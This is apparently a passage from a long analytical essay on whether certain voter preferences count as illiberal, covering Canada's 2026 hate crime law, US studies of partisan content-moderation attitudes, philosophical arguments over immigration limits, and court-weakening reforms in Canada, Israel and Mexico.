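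The Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to wilfully promote hatred by publicly displaying the Nazi swastika, the SS bolts, a noose, or any symbol that a listed terrorist entity principally uses. Displays for legitimate purposes such as journalism, education or art are exempt, and no prosecution can begin without the Attorney General's consent. The government decides which organisations are on the terrorist list, so it can extend the offence to a new flag by listing the organisation that flies it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the person flying the flag was wilfully promoting hatred.

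The Act also makes it a separate hate crime to commit any federal offence out of hatred based on race, religion, sex or several other characteristics. The hate crime often carries a higher maximum sentence than the underlying offence, so a man who breaks a synagogue window because he hates Jews can face a longer sentence than one who breaks it for fun.

The most bitter dispute was over Parliament's repeal of a defence for people who expressed, in good faith, an opinion on a religious subject or text. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported fears that prosecutors could now treat biblical passages condemning homosexual acts as promoting hatred, depending on the context and the speaker's comments. The government denies this. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026), the Act does not criminalise religious teaching, and prosecutors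 must still prove that a person promoted hatred wilfully.

Parliament did add a clause to reassure believers, stating that the law doesn't prohibit religious, political or scientific statements on matters of public interest unless the speaker wilfully promotes hatred by making them. But someone who doesn't wilfully promote hatred hasn't committed the offence anyway, so the clause can't help a preacher whose sermon would otherwise count as a crime, as the old defence could. CCCC's *Bill C-9* (2026), a commentary from an association of Christian charities, reports that neither chamber restored the defence, although lawyers, civil liberties organisations and many faith groups had asked for protection of religious expression.

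Both left-wing and right-wing politicians opposed the law. New India Abroad reported that when the House of Commons first passed the bill in March, the Bloc Québécois supported the Liberal government, while the Conservatives and the left-wing New Democrats voted against it. Some of the law's critics on the left worry more about protests than sermons. *The Realpolitik of the new Combatting Hate Act* (Haiven, 2026) argues that the law gives the police more discretion to interfere with demonstrations against Israel, and that it will discourage peaceful protest even if the courts eventually strike it down. A conservative pastor and a pro-Palestinian marcher can both regard the law as intolerant because of how it might affect their own side.

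On 29 November 2026, Bulmer (2026) reported one of British Columbia's first charges under the law (*Vernon man one of first charged with a hate crime in BC*).

### What Americans would remove

Critics of hate-speech rules often suspect that supporters want to protect only their own side. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a *conjoint experiment*, which randomly varies several features of an example to see which affect people's choices. In December 2023 the researchers recruited 3,357 people, matched to the US population on age, race, education, party and other characteristics. Participants imagined they were running a social media platform, read four descriptions of posts, and decided whether to remove each post and whether to deactivate the account.

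The descriptions varied in four ways:

- **Target:** black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people
- **Author's party**
- **Author's position:** private citizen, elected official or college professor
- **Severity:** from criticism, through incivility and dehumanising language, to incitement

Participants chose removal in 60.4% of cases when the target was black people, 58.6% for Jews, 54.8% for Palestinians and 54.6% for white people. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to act against posts targeting black people or Jews than posts targeting white people, and more likely to act as the language became more severe. The party of a post's author made no difference, and Republicans were no harder on professors than on anyone else. The main difference between the parties was that only Democrats gave posts targeting Palestinians priority over posts targeting white people.

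The parties differed much more in how much they would remove. For most kinds of post, Democrats were about 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act. The gap was largest, at 24.9 points, for removing dehumanising posts, and smallest, at 4.1 points, for deactivating accounts that had posted only criticism. Democrats were more willing to remove posts even when the posts attacked white people or came from other Democrats.

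Many participants misjudged the other party. Democrats thought Republicans would remove more posts about white people, and fewer about black people, than they actually did. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts about Jews and white people. At least for these groups, the suspicion that the other party protects only groups on its own side is largely mistaken.

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found a similar gap over false news. In the summer of 2021 they showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. They told participants that fact-checkers had established both headlines were false.

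| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some participants didn't believe the fact-checkers and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. But Appel and colleagues found that among people who agreed a headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

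Solomon and colleagues stress agreement and Appel and colleagues stress conflict, but both results make sense if people rank posts in roughly the same order but have different thresholds for removing them. Suppose that everyone gives a post the same rating from 0 to 10 for how bad it is, and that a typical Democrat would remove anything rated 4 or above, and a typical Republican anything rated 7 or above. They agree about which posts are worse, but disagree about whether to remove those rated from 4 to 6. Convincing them both that a headline is false may settle its rating, but not how bad a post must be before it is removed.

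In Appel and colleagues' experiment, Democrats were less willing to remove headlines that suited their own party (64%) than those that suited the other (75%), while Republicans treated both alike. Appel and colleagues estimate that about 62% of this effect arose because Democrats were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party. Solomon and colleagues found no comparable favouritism towards a post author's party. The results may differ because the headlines attacked politicians, so leaving one up could help a party, whereas the posts attacked racial and ethnic groups. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

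The agreement Solomon and colleagues found may also shrink when people judge real posts. Their participants read descriptions that stated how severe the language was, so nobody had to decide whether "They should all be sent back where they came from" is criticism of a policy or an attack on a people. Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray (2025), in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, found that Americans say they support free speech but will censor material they see as harmful and false, and that this material often comes from political opponents. Two people could therefore agree that dehumanising posts should be removed and still disagree about which posts are dehumanising. Solomon and colleagues also left out Muslims, Christians, immigrants and gay people, so their results don't cover disputes such as the Canadian one over sermons about homosexuality.

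The results also do not measure support for a criminal law. An American who would delete a racist post from a platform may still oppose jailing the person who wrote it. The party gap may not last either, since Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech.

While the gap exists, any filter that classifies these preferences will affect the parties unequally. Suppose it processed answers from 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans about removing dehumanising posts, with the same gap of 24.9 points. If the filter treated wanting the posts removed as illiberal, it would discard about 249 more answers from Democrats than from Republicans. If it treated wanting them left up as intolerant towards the people the posts attack, it would discard about 249 more answers from Republicans.

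## Limits on immigration

A limit on immigration mostly restricts people who live elsewhere and have no vote in the country that sets it, whereas speech laws restrict people who can vote to repeal them. If 60% of voters want the government to admit far fewer immigrants, the count includes the 40% who disagree but not the people who hoped to come. Whether the 60% have an illiberal preference depends largely on what a state owes to people outside it.

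### The case that liberals must open the border

The philosophers Christopher Freiman and Javier Hidalgo argue in *Liberalism or Immigration Restrictions, But Not Both* (2016) that a state cannot be liberal and also restrict immigration. Weltman sets out their reasoning in *Illiberal Immigrants and Liberalism's Commitment to Its Own Demise* (2020). Liberals put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a liberty, and usually only another liberty can justify the restriction. Freiman and Hidalgo hold that freedom of movement is as important as the other liberal freedoms, because people need it to work and associate with whomever they choose.

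Freiman and Hidalgo then apply the usual reasons for limiting immigration to other liberties. *Is Liberalism Committed to Its Own Demise?* (Joshi 2018) gives two examples: a government stops someone from becoming a painter because another job would add more to national income, or it limits how many children Buddhists may have because a larger Buddhist population would change the culture. Most liberals would call these rules illiberal even if a majority had voted for them. Freiman and Hidalgo say the same about turning away a foreign worker to protect the economy or the culture.

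In *Aliens and Citizens*, Joseph Carens (1987) uses Rawls's original position to argue for a right to migrate. In this thought experiment, people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides facts about themselves, such as their religion. Carens argues that the veil should hide their country too. He compares citizenship of a rich democracy to feudal privilege, since people inherit it and it greatly improves their prospects. Behind the veil, people would know that they might have been born in a poor country, or might love a foreigner. Carens argues that they would therefore insist on a right to migrate, as they would on religious freedom, because either might prove essential to their lives.

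As his main exception, Carens allows a state to limit immigration if the evidence supports a "reasonable expectation" that unlimited immigration would damage public order, and then only as far as necessary. He concedes that so many people might want to move to a country like the United States that some limits would probably be justified. But he rejects limits meant to protect citizens' incomes or a distinctive culture.

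Rawls assumed a closed society and later declined to extend the original position to all the world's individuals. Carens's extension will persuade anyone who already thinks that birthplace, like race, should make no difference to what people may claim from a state, but people who think citizens have special obligations to one another will not agree to put citizenship behind the veil of ignorance.

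Kukathas, who would let religious communities govern themselves as long as members can leave, argues that immigration controls also restrict citizens, because they limit whom citizens may employ, house or live with. In a passage quoted in *Only Libertarianism Can Provide a Robust Justification for Open Borders*, he writes that controls have encouraged "the regulation of private and commercial life" and the monitoring of schools, universities and professional organisations. Even if the state owes foreigners nothing, a citizen whose foreign husband can't get a visa loses the chance to live with him in her own country.

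Joshi doubts that every such loss of freedom is illiberal. Liberal states close parts of national parks while caribou are mating, require doctors to have licences, and forbid people to work for less than the minimum wage even if they are willing. These rules restrict movement, occupation or contract, often for economic or aesthetic reasons. Freiman and Hidalgo need to explain why liberalism allows these rules but not visa requirements.

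Freiman and Hidalgo conceded much of this in 2022, in *Only Libertarianism*. Unlike Rawls, libertarians treat freedom of contract and the ownership of businesses and other productive property as basic liberties. A Rawlsian liberal may therefore let the state stop an employer from hiring foreigners, just as it may stop the employer from paying very low wages. Freiman and Hidalgo conclude that only libertarianism rules out immigration limits in nearly all circumstances. They suggest that this should make supporters of open borders view libertarianism more favorably, but admit that it also gives people who reject libertarianism reason to doubt the case for open borders. On this later view, a voter can want substantial limits and still be a Rawlsian liberal.

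### Whether citizens may refuse to associate

The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman defends limits on immigration by appealing to freedom of association, which liberals already accept. People may turn down a marriage proposal, and a congregation may turn away someone who wants to join. Wellman argues that a legitimate state's citizens may likewise decide whom to admit. His main evidence that states have such a right, quoted in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?* (Vinx 2015), is that nobody thinks it would be permissible to force Canada into a trade agreement or Slovenia into the European Union.

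In Wellman's view, a state that has done enough to meet its international obligations may close its border to even the neediest applicants. This is the philosopher Michael Blake's summary, which *Immigration and the "right to exclude"* (2012) quotes.

Vinx replies that a state differs from a congregation. A congregation may turn people away, and expel existing members, because its members need not worship with anyone against their will, but a state may not expel a citizen because other citizens would rather not live with him. The state's right to refuse a merger must therefore belong to the state as a whole, like its right to make laws, and not to citizens choosing their associates. So it doesn't automatically include a right to refuse individuals. For example, Slovenia could be entitled to stay out of the European Union without being entitled to turn away a Brazilian nurse.

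This is a good objection to Wellman's argument, though it doesn't show that states have no right to exclude people. Vinx accepts that such a right might have some other basis. Carens adds that private clubs may choose their members freely, but public bodies, including states, must treat people equally. Defenders of limits can answer that a state owes equal treatment only to its members. Carens thinks that answer describes what states do without justifying it, since states once denied equal treatment to women, black people and workers too.

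### Self-determination and shared culture

The political theorist David Miller bases the right to exclude immigrants on the public culture that citizens share. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that people have an interest in controlling this culture because "they want to be able to shape the way that their nation develops". Immigration changes the culture, so citizens who want a say in its future need some control over who comes.

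Hidalgo's *Freedom, Immigration, and Adequate Options* quotes Miller's view that a person can demand "an adequate range of options", including a reasonable choice of occupation, religion and marriage partner. On this view, people who can't get this at home may have a right to move. But if they have adequate options and simply prefer another country, their wish to move is more like a wish to own an Aston Martin, which puts nobody under an obligation.

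Hidalgo replies with the case of Bradley, who is healthy, has substantial savings and receives several job offers. He most wants to work at the firm where his friends work, but a man called Ron stands outside it with a gun and tells him to turn back. Ron wrongs Bradley even though Bradley has plenty of other options. The example shows that having enough options doesn't make every restriction acceptable, but it leaves open whether a state resembles Ron, and Hidalgo acknowledges that there may be moral differences between them. Miller's defenders could say that Ron has no claim to decide who works at the firm, whereas citizens have a claim to decide who settles in their country.

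Another reply to the argument about culture is that foreign films and the loss of religious faith also change a culture, as Joshi (2021) points out in *Immigration*, but it would be illiberal to ban either. Migration within a country changes culture too. Carens recalls that Californians wanted to keep out poor Oklahomans during the Depression, and no liberal state today lets its regions exclude people in this way. He also thinks places can stay distinctive without border controls, since Seattle has more in common with Vancouver than with many American towns.

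Joshi, in a later chapter also titled *Immigration*, responds to the comparison with internal migration. If a couple own a house, neither may stop the other from walking into the kitchen, but either may keep a stranger out, even if only because they don't want company. Freedom to move around inside therefore doesn't imply freedom to enter. The house analogy works only if citizens have a similar joint claim to their country. Miller thinks they have some such claim. Libertarians deny it because they think land belongs to individual owners, who may invite anyone they like.

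### Whether liberals must admit people who would end liberalism

Joshi also argues that limits can protect liberty. He imagines a country called Liberal Democracy, with 10 million people, and a much poorer one called Theocracy, with 200 million, most of whom support executing blasphemers and giving women fewer rights. If Liberal Democracy abolished visas, half of Theocracy's population would move there within five years for economic reasons, outnumbering the original residents by ten to one. Joshi supposes that so many people arriving so quickly would largely keep their old norms and, if they could vote, would soon bring in laws that reflected them.

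Joshi thinks it implausible that liberalism requires a country to let this happen. Keeping the border closed would protect the original residents' freedom of speech and religion, so even someone who thinks liberty may be restricted only to protect liberty could support it. In his later chapter, he stresses that fellow citizens have power over one another because their votes decide what the law punishes and how much tax people pay.

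Weltman answers that liberalism can be committed to its own demise, as a soldier can be committed to an act that will kill him. The liberties of the people shut out also count, and sometimes they count for more. Weltman thinks that a liberal country would have had to admit thousands of Jewish refugees during the Holocaust if the only alternative was to send them back to the Nazis, even if admitting them would have turned it into an illiberal but otherwise decent country.

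His example shows that preserving a liberal state can't justify every exclusion, but it doesn't settle Joshi's case, where most of the migrants want higher incomes and are not fleeing death. Whether exclusion is justified in that case depends on how much weight the migrants' freedom to move deserves relative to the residents' freedom of speech and religion.

Joshi leaves open whether any real country resembles Liberal Democracy. Carens warns that people made similar predictions in the nineteenth century about Catholic and Jewish immigrants from Europe and about all Asians and Africans, and he thinks history proved them wrong. Locke's case against tolerating Catholics also relied on beliefs that an opponent attributed to them. Even if the prediction about Theocracy were right, it would support admitting people slowly more than a complete ban, which would also exclude atheists and gay people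 trying to escape Theocracy's laws.

### How much foreigners' claims count

These theories differ mainly in how much weight they give to a foreigner's claim to enter.

| View | A foreigner's claim to enter | Is a strict limit illiberal? |
|---|---|---|
| Freiman and Hidalgo in 2016, and Carens | Full: much the same as a citizen's claim to move within the country | Yes, except to protect liberty or public order |
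| Miller | Partial: strong only for people without adequate options at home | Only if it keeps out people who lack such options |
| Wellman | Absent, if the state meets its international obligations in other ways | No |
| Theories about what fellow citizens owe one another | Absent | Only if it violates a citizen's basic liberty |

The last row is compatible with Kukathas's point about citizens. A strict limit that also keeps out citizens' spouses could be illiberal even if foreigners have no claims, provided living with one's spouse in one's own country is a basic liberty.

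The weight given to foreigners can matter more than filtering citizens' preferences. Suppose that admitting 100,000 people would benefit each of them by 50 units and cost each of a million citizens one unit. If everyone counts equally, the gain is 5 million units and the loss is 1 million, so a utilitarian would admit them. If each foreigner counts for a tenth as much as a citizen, the gain falls to 500,000 and the utilitarian would refuse. Now suppose that a tenth of the citizens lose only because they dislike the newcomers' race, and a filter removes their preferences. The loss falls to 900,000, which changes neither decision.

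In weighing the utilitarian case for open borders, Carens favours leaving out preferences such as a white racist's unhappiness at having to associate with people of colour, though he doesn't defend the exclusion in his article. He thinks excluding them hardly affects the result, because so many poor and oppressed people would gain from moving that utilitarianism would probably favour much more open borders even if every prejudice counted.

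### One cap and three reasons

Suppose three voters want the government to admit no more than 100,000 immigrants a year. A tenant thinks more people would push up rents, a cleaner wants to protect the wages of low-paid workers like herself, and a retired man dislikes the race of many of the applicants. All three give the same answer to a survey question about the cap.

| Test | The tenant (housing) | The cleaner (low wages) | The retired man (race) |
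|---|---|---|---|
| Freiman and Hidalgo: only liberty justifies restricting liberty | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Carens: limits only for public order | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Wellman: citizens may refuse to associate | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless something weightier overrides the right |
| Miller: the people turned away must have adequate options | Kept if they do | Kept if they do | Kept if they do |
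| Rawls: reasons that fellow citizens could accept | Kept | Kept | Excluded |
| Dworkin: no preferences about other people's lives | Kept | Kept only for her own wages | Excluded |
| Harsanyi: no malice | Kept | Kept | Excluded |

The first four tests give the same or nearly the same result for all three voters, because they depend on what the cap does to people or on whether citizens have the right to impose it. The last three tests distinguish the retired man from the other two, but only if someone knows why he wants the cap.

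Vinx reports a concession that qualifies Wellman's entry for the retired man. The law may force an all-white golf club to admit people of colour, so freedom of association can give way to other considerations. This concession helps most when the rule itself mentions race. The White Australia policy, Carens's example, excluded people on racial grounds, so anyone can object to it without asking about its supporters' motives. A cap of 100,000 contains no such evidence of racial exclusion.

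Freiman and Hidalgo's test also sometimes depends on a voter's reasons. A fourth voter might support the same cap because he fears that too many newcomers would vote to abolish free speech. His reason is about liberty, so he could pass the test if the evidence supported his fear, even though the cap would keep out the same people.

The political theorist Stephen Macedo takes worries like the cleaner's seriously, and argues that harm to a country's poorest workers is a reason to limit immigration. But Gadomski, in *Borders, Movement, and Global Egalitarianism*, reports considerable agreement among researchers that immigration has only modest effects on the receiving country's labour market, though some studies find losses for earlier immigrants and some low-paid workers. One study of the United States found worse effects on native workers in states with lower minimum wages. Harsanyi would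 correct any factual mistakes behind the cleaner's preference and then count it, rather than discard it, as a filter would. After the correction, the cleaner might want a higher minimum wage instead of a cap on immigration.

### How many voters a filter would exclude

A filter that treated support for substantial immigration limits as illiberal would remove a very large share of voters. Hidalgo cites 2006 work by the economist Lant Pritchett, who found that most people in most high-income countries wanted less immigration and very few wanted more. Opinion may have changed since then, but the filter would also catch people content with the present level, because present limits already keep out many people for economic or cultural reasons.

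Suppose 50 of 100 voters want less immigration, 40 want the same amount and 10 want more. A filter that excludes only voters who want new limits leaves 50. A filter that consistently applies Freiman and Hidalgo's 2016 premise leaves at most the 10 who want more, and it excludes any of them who would still turn away ordinary workers. The vote on immigration would then be close to unanimous, because the filter would have removed almost everyone who disagreed.

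The remaining voters would agree more with philosophers than with the public. Joshi quotes Ryan Pevnick, who defends a right to exclude immigrants, calling open borders "the dominant position among academics writing about justice and immigration". If those academics wrote the filter, they could exclude most of the electorate by applying a principle many of their colleagues accept.

The same premise would also exclude people on the left, for reasons unrelated to immigration. *Only Libertarianism* accepts that a freedom of contract strong enough to protect an employer who hires a foreigner also protects an employer who pays less than the minimum wage. A filter based on that freedom would have to discard support for minimum wage laws too, including the cleaner's.

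## Giving majorities more power over courts

In many countries, courts can refuse to apply a law that they think violates somebody's rights, a power known as *judicial review*. Majoritarian reforms weaken this power or change who holds it. For example, parliament may gain the right to override judgments, voters may start electing judges, or a government may add seats to a court and fill them with allies. A voter who wants parliament to be able to override the constitutional court is asking to change who decides whether policies violate rights, not for a particular policy such as lower immigration. Elections continue after these reforms, and people may not lose any freedoms immediately, but they do lose a protection they might need later.

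### The case for settling rights by vote

The best-known argument for leaving rights to elected legislatures comes from a defender of hate-speech laws. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, imagines a society that meets four conditions:

- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and every adult can vote.
- Its courts also work reasonably well.
- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
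- They disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

Waldron argues that such a society should settle its disagreements about rights in the legislature. He opposes only *strong* judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law or change its effect. Under *weak* review, courts can examine and criticise a law, but the law stays in force.

Waldron's argument has two parts. First, he sees no good reason to think that judges protect rights better than legislators do. In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual conduct between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment for murder, all without a court's prompting. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. He also thinks that judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of a bill of rights, which distracts them from the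 moral question.

Second, Waldron thinks strong review is unfair to voters. A citizen who loses a vote in parliament can at least be told that her representative's vote counted as much as anyone else's. If she loses in court, a handful of people she can't remove have decided the matter. They also decide by majority, so five judges on the US Supreme Court defeat four, however good the four judges' arguments are. Legislators vote as equals because they represent citizens who are equals, but Waldron finds no similar reason for counting judges' votes equally, since judges represent nobody.

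If Waldron is right, a person can want to weaken a court because she takes rights seriously and thinks her fellow citizens do too. A filter that treated every wish to weaken courts as illiberal would exclude her along with people who want to persecute a minority.

### Whether majorities would judge their own case

The traditional objection is that nobody should be the judge in their own case. A bill of rights limits what a majority may do, so a majority that decides what the bill means sets its own limits.

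Waldron replies that somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it will be judging their own view. A supreme court that decides how far its own powers extend is in the same position as the majority. He also argues that losing a vote about rights is not in itself oppression. He distinguishes the people who win a vote, the *decisional* majority, from the people whose interests are at stake, the *topical* majority. When white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege, the two majorities coincide, and the term "tyranny of the majority" fits. On abortion they don't coincide, because many women oppose abortion rights and many men support them.

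The distinction also shows the limits of Waldron's argument. He accepts that the argument fails for minorities who face pervasive prejudice and have few allies, though he adds that courts will help them only if judges are less prejudiced than voters. Defenders of judicial review tend to assume that sympathy for minorities is concentrated among the elite, but Waldron thinks this varies from case to case.

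Dworkin offered a different defence, arguing that majority decisions are legitimate only among people who treat one another with equal concern, so a court does not damage democracy when it correctly strikes down a law that denies such concern. He accepted that a court's mistake damages democracy as much as a legislature's. Waldron replied that no society holds the correct view of everyone's rights. But if legitimacy requires only that people try in good faith to respect one another's rights, the society Waldron describes already meets that requirement.

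Even if legislatures have the fairer procedure, they may reach worse decisions. *In Defense of Judicial Review* points out that opponents of judicial review need to show that any better protection of rights is not worth the loss of fairness. One reason to expect better protection is that a law has to get past both parliament and the court. Suppose that each misses 20% of the laws that violate rights, and that their mistakes are independent. Only 4% of those laws would get past both. But if each also wrongly blocks 10% of harmless laws, together they would block 19%.

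This trade-off is worthwhile if violating a right is much worse than blocking a useful law, just as convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. It is less clearly worthwhile when the blocked law itself protects someone's rights. A court that strikes down a hate-speech law may be protecting the speaker from oppression or leaving a minority exposed to it. Anyone who treats wrongly upholding that law as worse than wrongly striking it down has already sided with the speaker.

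### The same powers in different countries

If weakening judicial review were illiberal in itself, several countries that few people call illiberal would fail the test.

| Country | When a court thinks a law violates rights | Who can have the last word |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | It may declare the law incompatible with human rights, but the law stays in force | Parliament |
| New Zealand | It looks for a reading that respects rights, and may declare that the law does not | Parliament |
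| Canada | It may refuse to apply the law, unless the legislature has used its override | The legislature on some rights, the courts on others |
| United States | It may refuse to apply the law | The Supreme Court, unless the Constitution is amended |

British ministers can use a fast-track procedure to change a law after a court has declared it incompatible, but they don't have to. In 2007, a Scottish court made such a declaration about the ban on prisoners voting, and Parliament left the ban in the statute. Since 2022, New Zealand's government has had to respond to such declarations, but parliament can still leave the law unchanged.

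Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a province keep a law in force for renewable five-year periods despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. It does not apply to the right to vote. In 2006, Waldron classed Canada as a country with strong judicial review because its legislatures rarely used the clause. He also thought the clause forced legislatures to misrepresent their position, since a legislature that disagrees with judges about what a right means has to appear to be overriding the right itself.

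### Quebec's law on religious symbols

Quebec invoked the override when it passed a law known as Bill 21 in 2019, and renewed the override in 2024 (Percival, 2026, *Canada’s Supreme Court upholds muslim headscarf ban in landmark ruling*). The law forbids public school teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other officials to wear religious symbols at work, including headscarves, turbans, skullcaps and crosses.

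Supporters say the law separates religion from the state. ABC News' *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols* (2026) traces this secularism to Quebec's rejection of the Catholic Church's once-dominant influence. Opponents say the law discriminates against religious minorities, especially Muslim women, some of whom must choose between their headscarves and their careers.

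In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (27 November 2026), six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges held that Quebec had met the conditions for using the override. CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner as saying that a legislature needs neither an earlier court ruling nor "any substantive justification" to use it. The judges could therefore uphold Bill 21 without deciding whether Quebec's reasons for it were good enough, whereas in *S.A.S. v. France* the European Court of Human Rights had to assess France's reasons for banning face coverings.

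The judges unanimously rejected the law's ban on face coverings for members of Quebec's legislature, because it restricts democratic rights that the override does not apply to. A Canadian legislature can therefore set aside religious freedom but not the right to take part in elections, which resembles the distinction between illiberal and undemocratic measures.

The judges split four to three over a separate clause that guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". The majority treated it as a guide to interpreting other rights, while the dissenters would have used it to strike down the ban. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, agrees with the dissenters. An early draft had explicitly allowed the override to apply to sex equality, but the drafters removed those words after feminist organisations lobbied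 against them.

Four judges also thought that courts may declare that a law violates rights even while the override keeps it in force. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this settles the question, because only one of the four needed to answer it to reach his conclusion. A nine-judge panel will hear a Saskatchewan case on the same issue in March 2027. If the panel confirms that courts have this power, Canadian courts facing an override will be in much the same position as British ones. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that lawyers already expect the Bill 21 ruling to encourage challenges to laws that use the override.

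Defenders of the override rely on elections to restrain it. Navarro-Génie (2026), in *The Last Word Should Stay with the People We Elect*, notes that no Canadian legislature can sit for more than five years, so in practice an election falls between each use of the clause and its renewal. Rovinsky (2026), in *The Charter's Missing Safeguard*, replies that elections offer little protection when most voters support the restriction. Quebec's experience supports Rovinsky's view. The province has changed premiers since it passed Bill 21, and the new premier also opposed any ruling against the law.

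Waldron's distinction also helps here. The people whose careers are at stake are mostly members of small religious minorities, while most of the voters who decide the matter don't wear anything the law forbids. That is close to the alignment that worries Waldron, though many Quebecers who oppose the law don't wear religious symbols either.

A person can support the override without supporting Bill 21. Provinces have also used the clause for laws restricting transgender rights and for orders sending strikers back to work. A similar clause in the United States before 1935 could have saved labour laws that courts struck down. A trade unionist might therefore support or oppose an override depending on which country and decade she has in mind.

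### Israel's reform and the ruling against it

In January 2023, days after taking office, Israel's justice minister Yariv Levin announced a plan to weaken the courts. *Four years on, Levin's judicial overhaul leaves Israel divided* (Zimuky, 2026) lists its main parts. Politicians would have more influence over choosing judges. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, could override the Supreme Court, which would lose its power to strike down Basic Laws, the country's nearest equivalent to a constitution. Courts could no longer cancel government decisions for being unreasonable, and the plan would also redefine the attorney general's role. Critics said the plan would let a government that already controlled the Knesset act without effective oversight.

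The Knesset passed the part about unreasonable decisions in July 2023. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court struck it down by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges held that the Court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, and the majority found that this amendment severely damaged Israel's democratic character. The Court had decided the limits of its own power by a single vote, so opponents of the ruling could apply the traditional objection to majorities to the Court itself.

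Waldron's argument gives Levin less support than it first appears to, because it concerns laws that a legislature has passed. Waldron notes that almost everyone accepts that courts may hold governments to the law, and reviewing ministers' decisions for unreasonableness is closer to that than to reviewing legislation. In January 2023, for instance, the Court blocked the appointment of Aryeh Deri as a minister after his conviction for tax offences, and most of the judges considered the appointment extremely unreasonable. Waldron's argument better fits the proposed override of rulings on legislation, if Israel meets his conditions.

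In 2025 the Knesset gave politicians more influence over judicial appointments. After the election of October 2026, a new majority set out to reverse this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*, the repeal passed the first of four votes by 67 to 47 on 18 November. Levin called the repeal corrupt because it would return the bar association's representatives to the committee that chooses judges. Efrat Rayten, one of its sponsors, said the bills were meant "to repair". The new majority might restore the courts' independence, using the same parliamentary power that the previous majority used to reduce it.

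### Mexico's elected judges

In Mexico, a constitutional amendment of September 2024 replaced appointed federal judges with elected ones. On 1 June 2025 Mexicans voted for all nine members of a smaller Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges, with the rest to follow in a later election. About 13% of registered voters took part.

Supporters said elections would make a corrupt and privileged judiciary answer to the public. They could also say elections would answer Waldron's complaint that judges represent nobody. Liberal democracies can also have elected judges, since most American states elect at least some of theirs.

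Critics worried more about how candidates reached the ballot. Committees chosen by the president, Congress and the judiciary selected them, and the governing party, Morena, controlled the presidency and Congress. During the campaign, people distributed lists telling voters which candidates to choose, and all nine winning Supreme Court candidates appeared on them. If the same party wins the legislature and the court, the court gains a popular mandate but may stop acting as a check. Waldron argues that the more American judges' authority comes from politics, the weaker the case for treating their judgment as distinct from politics.

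It is also unclear whether Mexico meets Waldron's condition that democratic institutions be in good order. In 2024 Morena and its allies won about 55% of the vote for the lower house but nearly three quarters of its seats, more than the two thirds needed there to amend the constitution. Someone who accepts Waldron's argument could reject the reform because of that gap, or accept it because Waldron doesn't require a perfect electoral system.

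### Content, sequence or purpose

A test based on *content* depends only on the powers that a reform creates, so its result must be the same for the same arrangement in New Zealand and Israel. Either millions of New Zealanders who are satisfied with their constitution have an illiberal preference, or an Israeli who wants something similar doesn't.

A more careful comparison covers the whole constitution. Canada has provinces, Britain has a second chamber and is subject to the European Court of Human Rights, and Israel has no provinces, second chamber or comparable court above it. But New Zealand has none of these either, and Waldron has argued that its single chamber may put it outside his argument. So formal rules can't explain why so many people trust New Zealand's parliament with powers they would deny the Knesset. They are judging how each country's politicians will behave.

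The content of a preference at least distinguishes changing a court's powers from ignoring its judgments. Helm (2026), in *Israeli government's vow to defy Supreme Court ruling causes alarm*, reports that opponents feared a constitutional crisis when Israel's government promised in July 2026 to defy a ruling. When a government passes an override law, people know in advance which rulings it can set aside, but if it simply disobeys, they can't rely on any ruling.

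Another explanation is sequence. New Zealand never gave its courts the power to strike down laws, so its politicians have long governed without that check. Politicians in a country that removes the check may not have the same habits. The order of events also affects legitimacy. Zimuky reports that Levin's party held back its plan until after the 2022 election, while Morena campaigned on judicial elections before winning in 2024. In 2026 Levin did tell voters what he intended, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yariv Levin vows to reshape Supreme Court if Right wins Israeli elections*. But Mexico's more open campaign led to a far more thorough replacement of judges than Israel's, so consulting voters first doesn't make a reform moderate.

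The result also depends on the starting point. In a 1995 ruling, Israel's Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down ordinary laws, and Levin's supporters say they want to restore the earlier balance. His opponents start from the system as it stood in 2022 and see him as dismantling it.

Reforms that are harmless individually may be dangerous in combination. In *Justifying supranational responses to the anti-constitutionalist challenge*, Körtvélyesi and Majtényi (2020) argue that almost every constitution contains some provisions favouring a dominant ethnic group or religion, but a "critical mass" of them can hollow out a democracy. The same reasoning seems sound for limits on courts. It is useful for judging a government's record over several years, but much less so for judging a voter's support for a single reform, since the voter may want that reform and none of the others.

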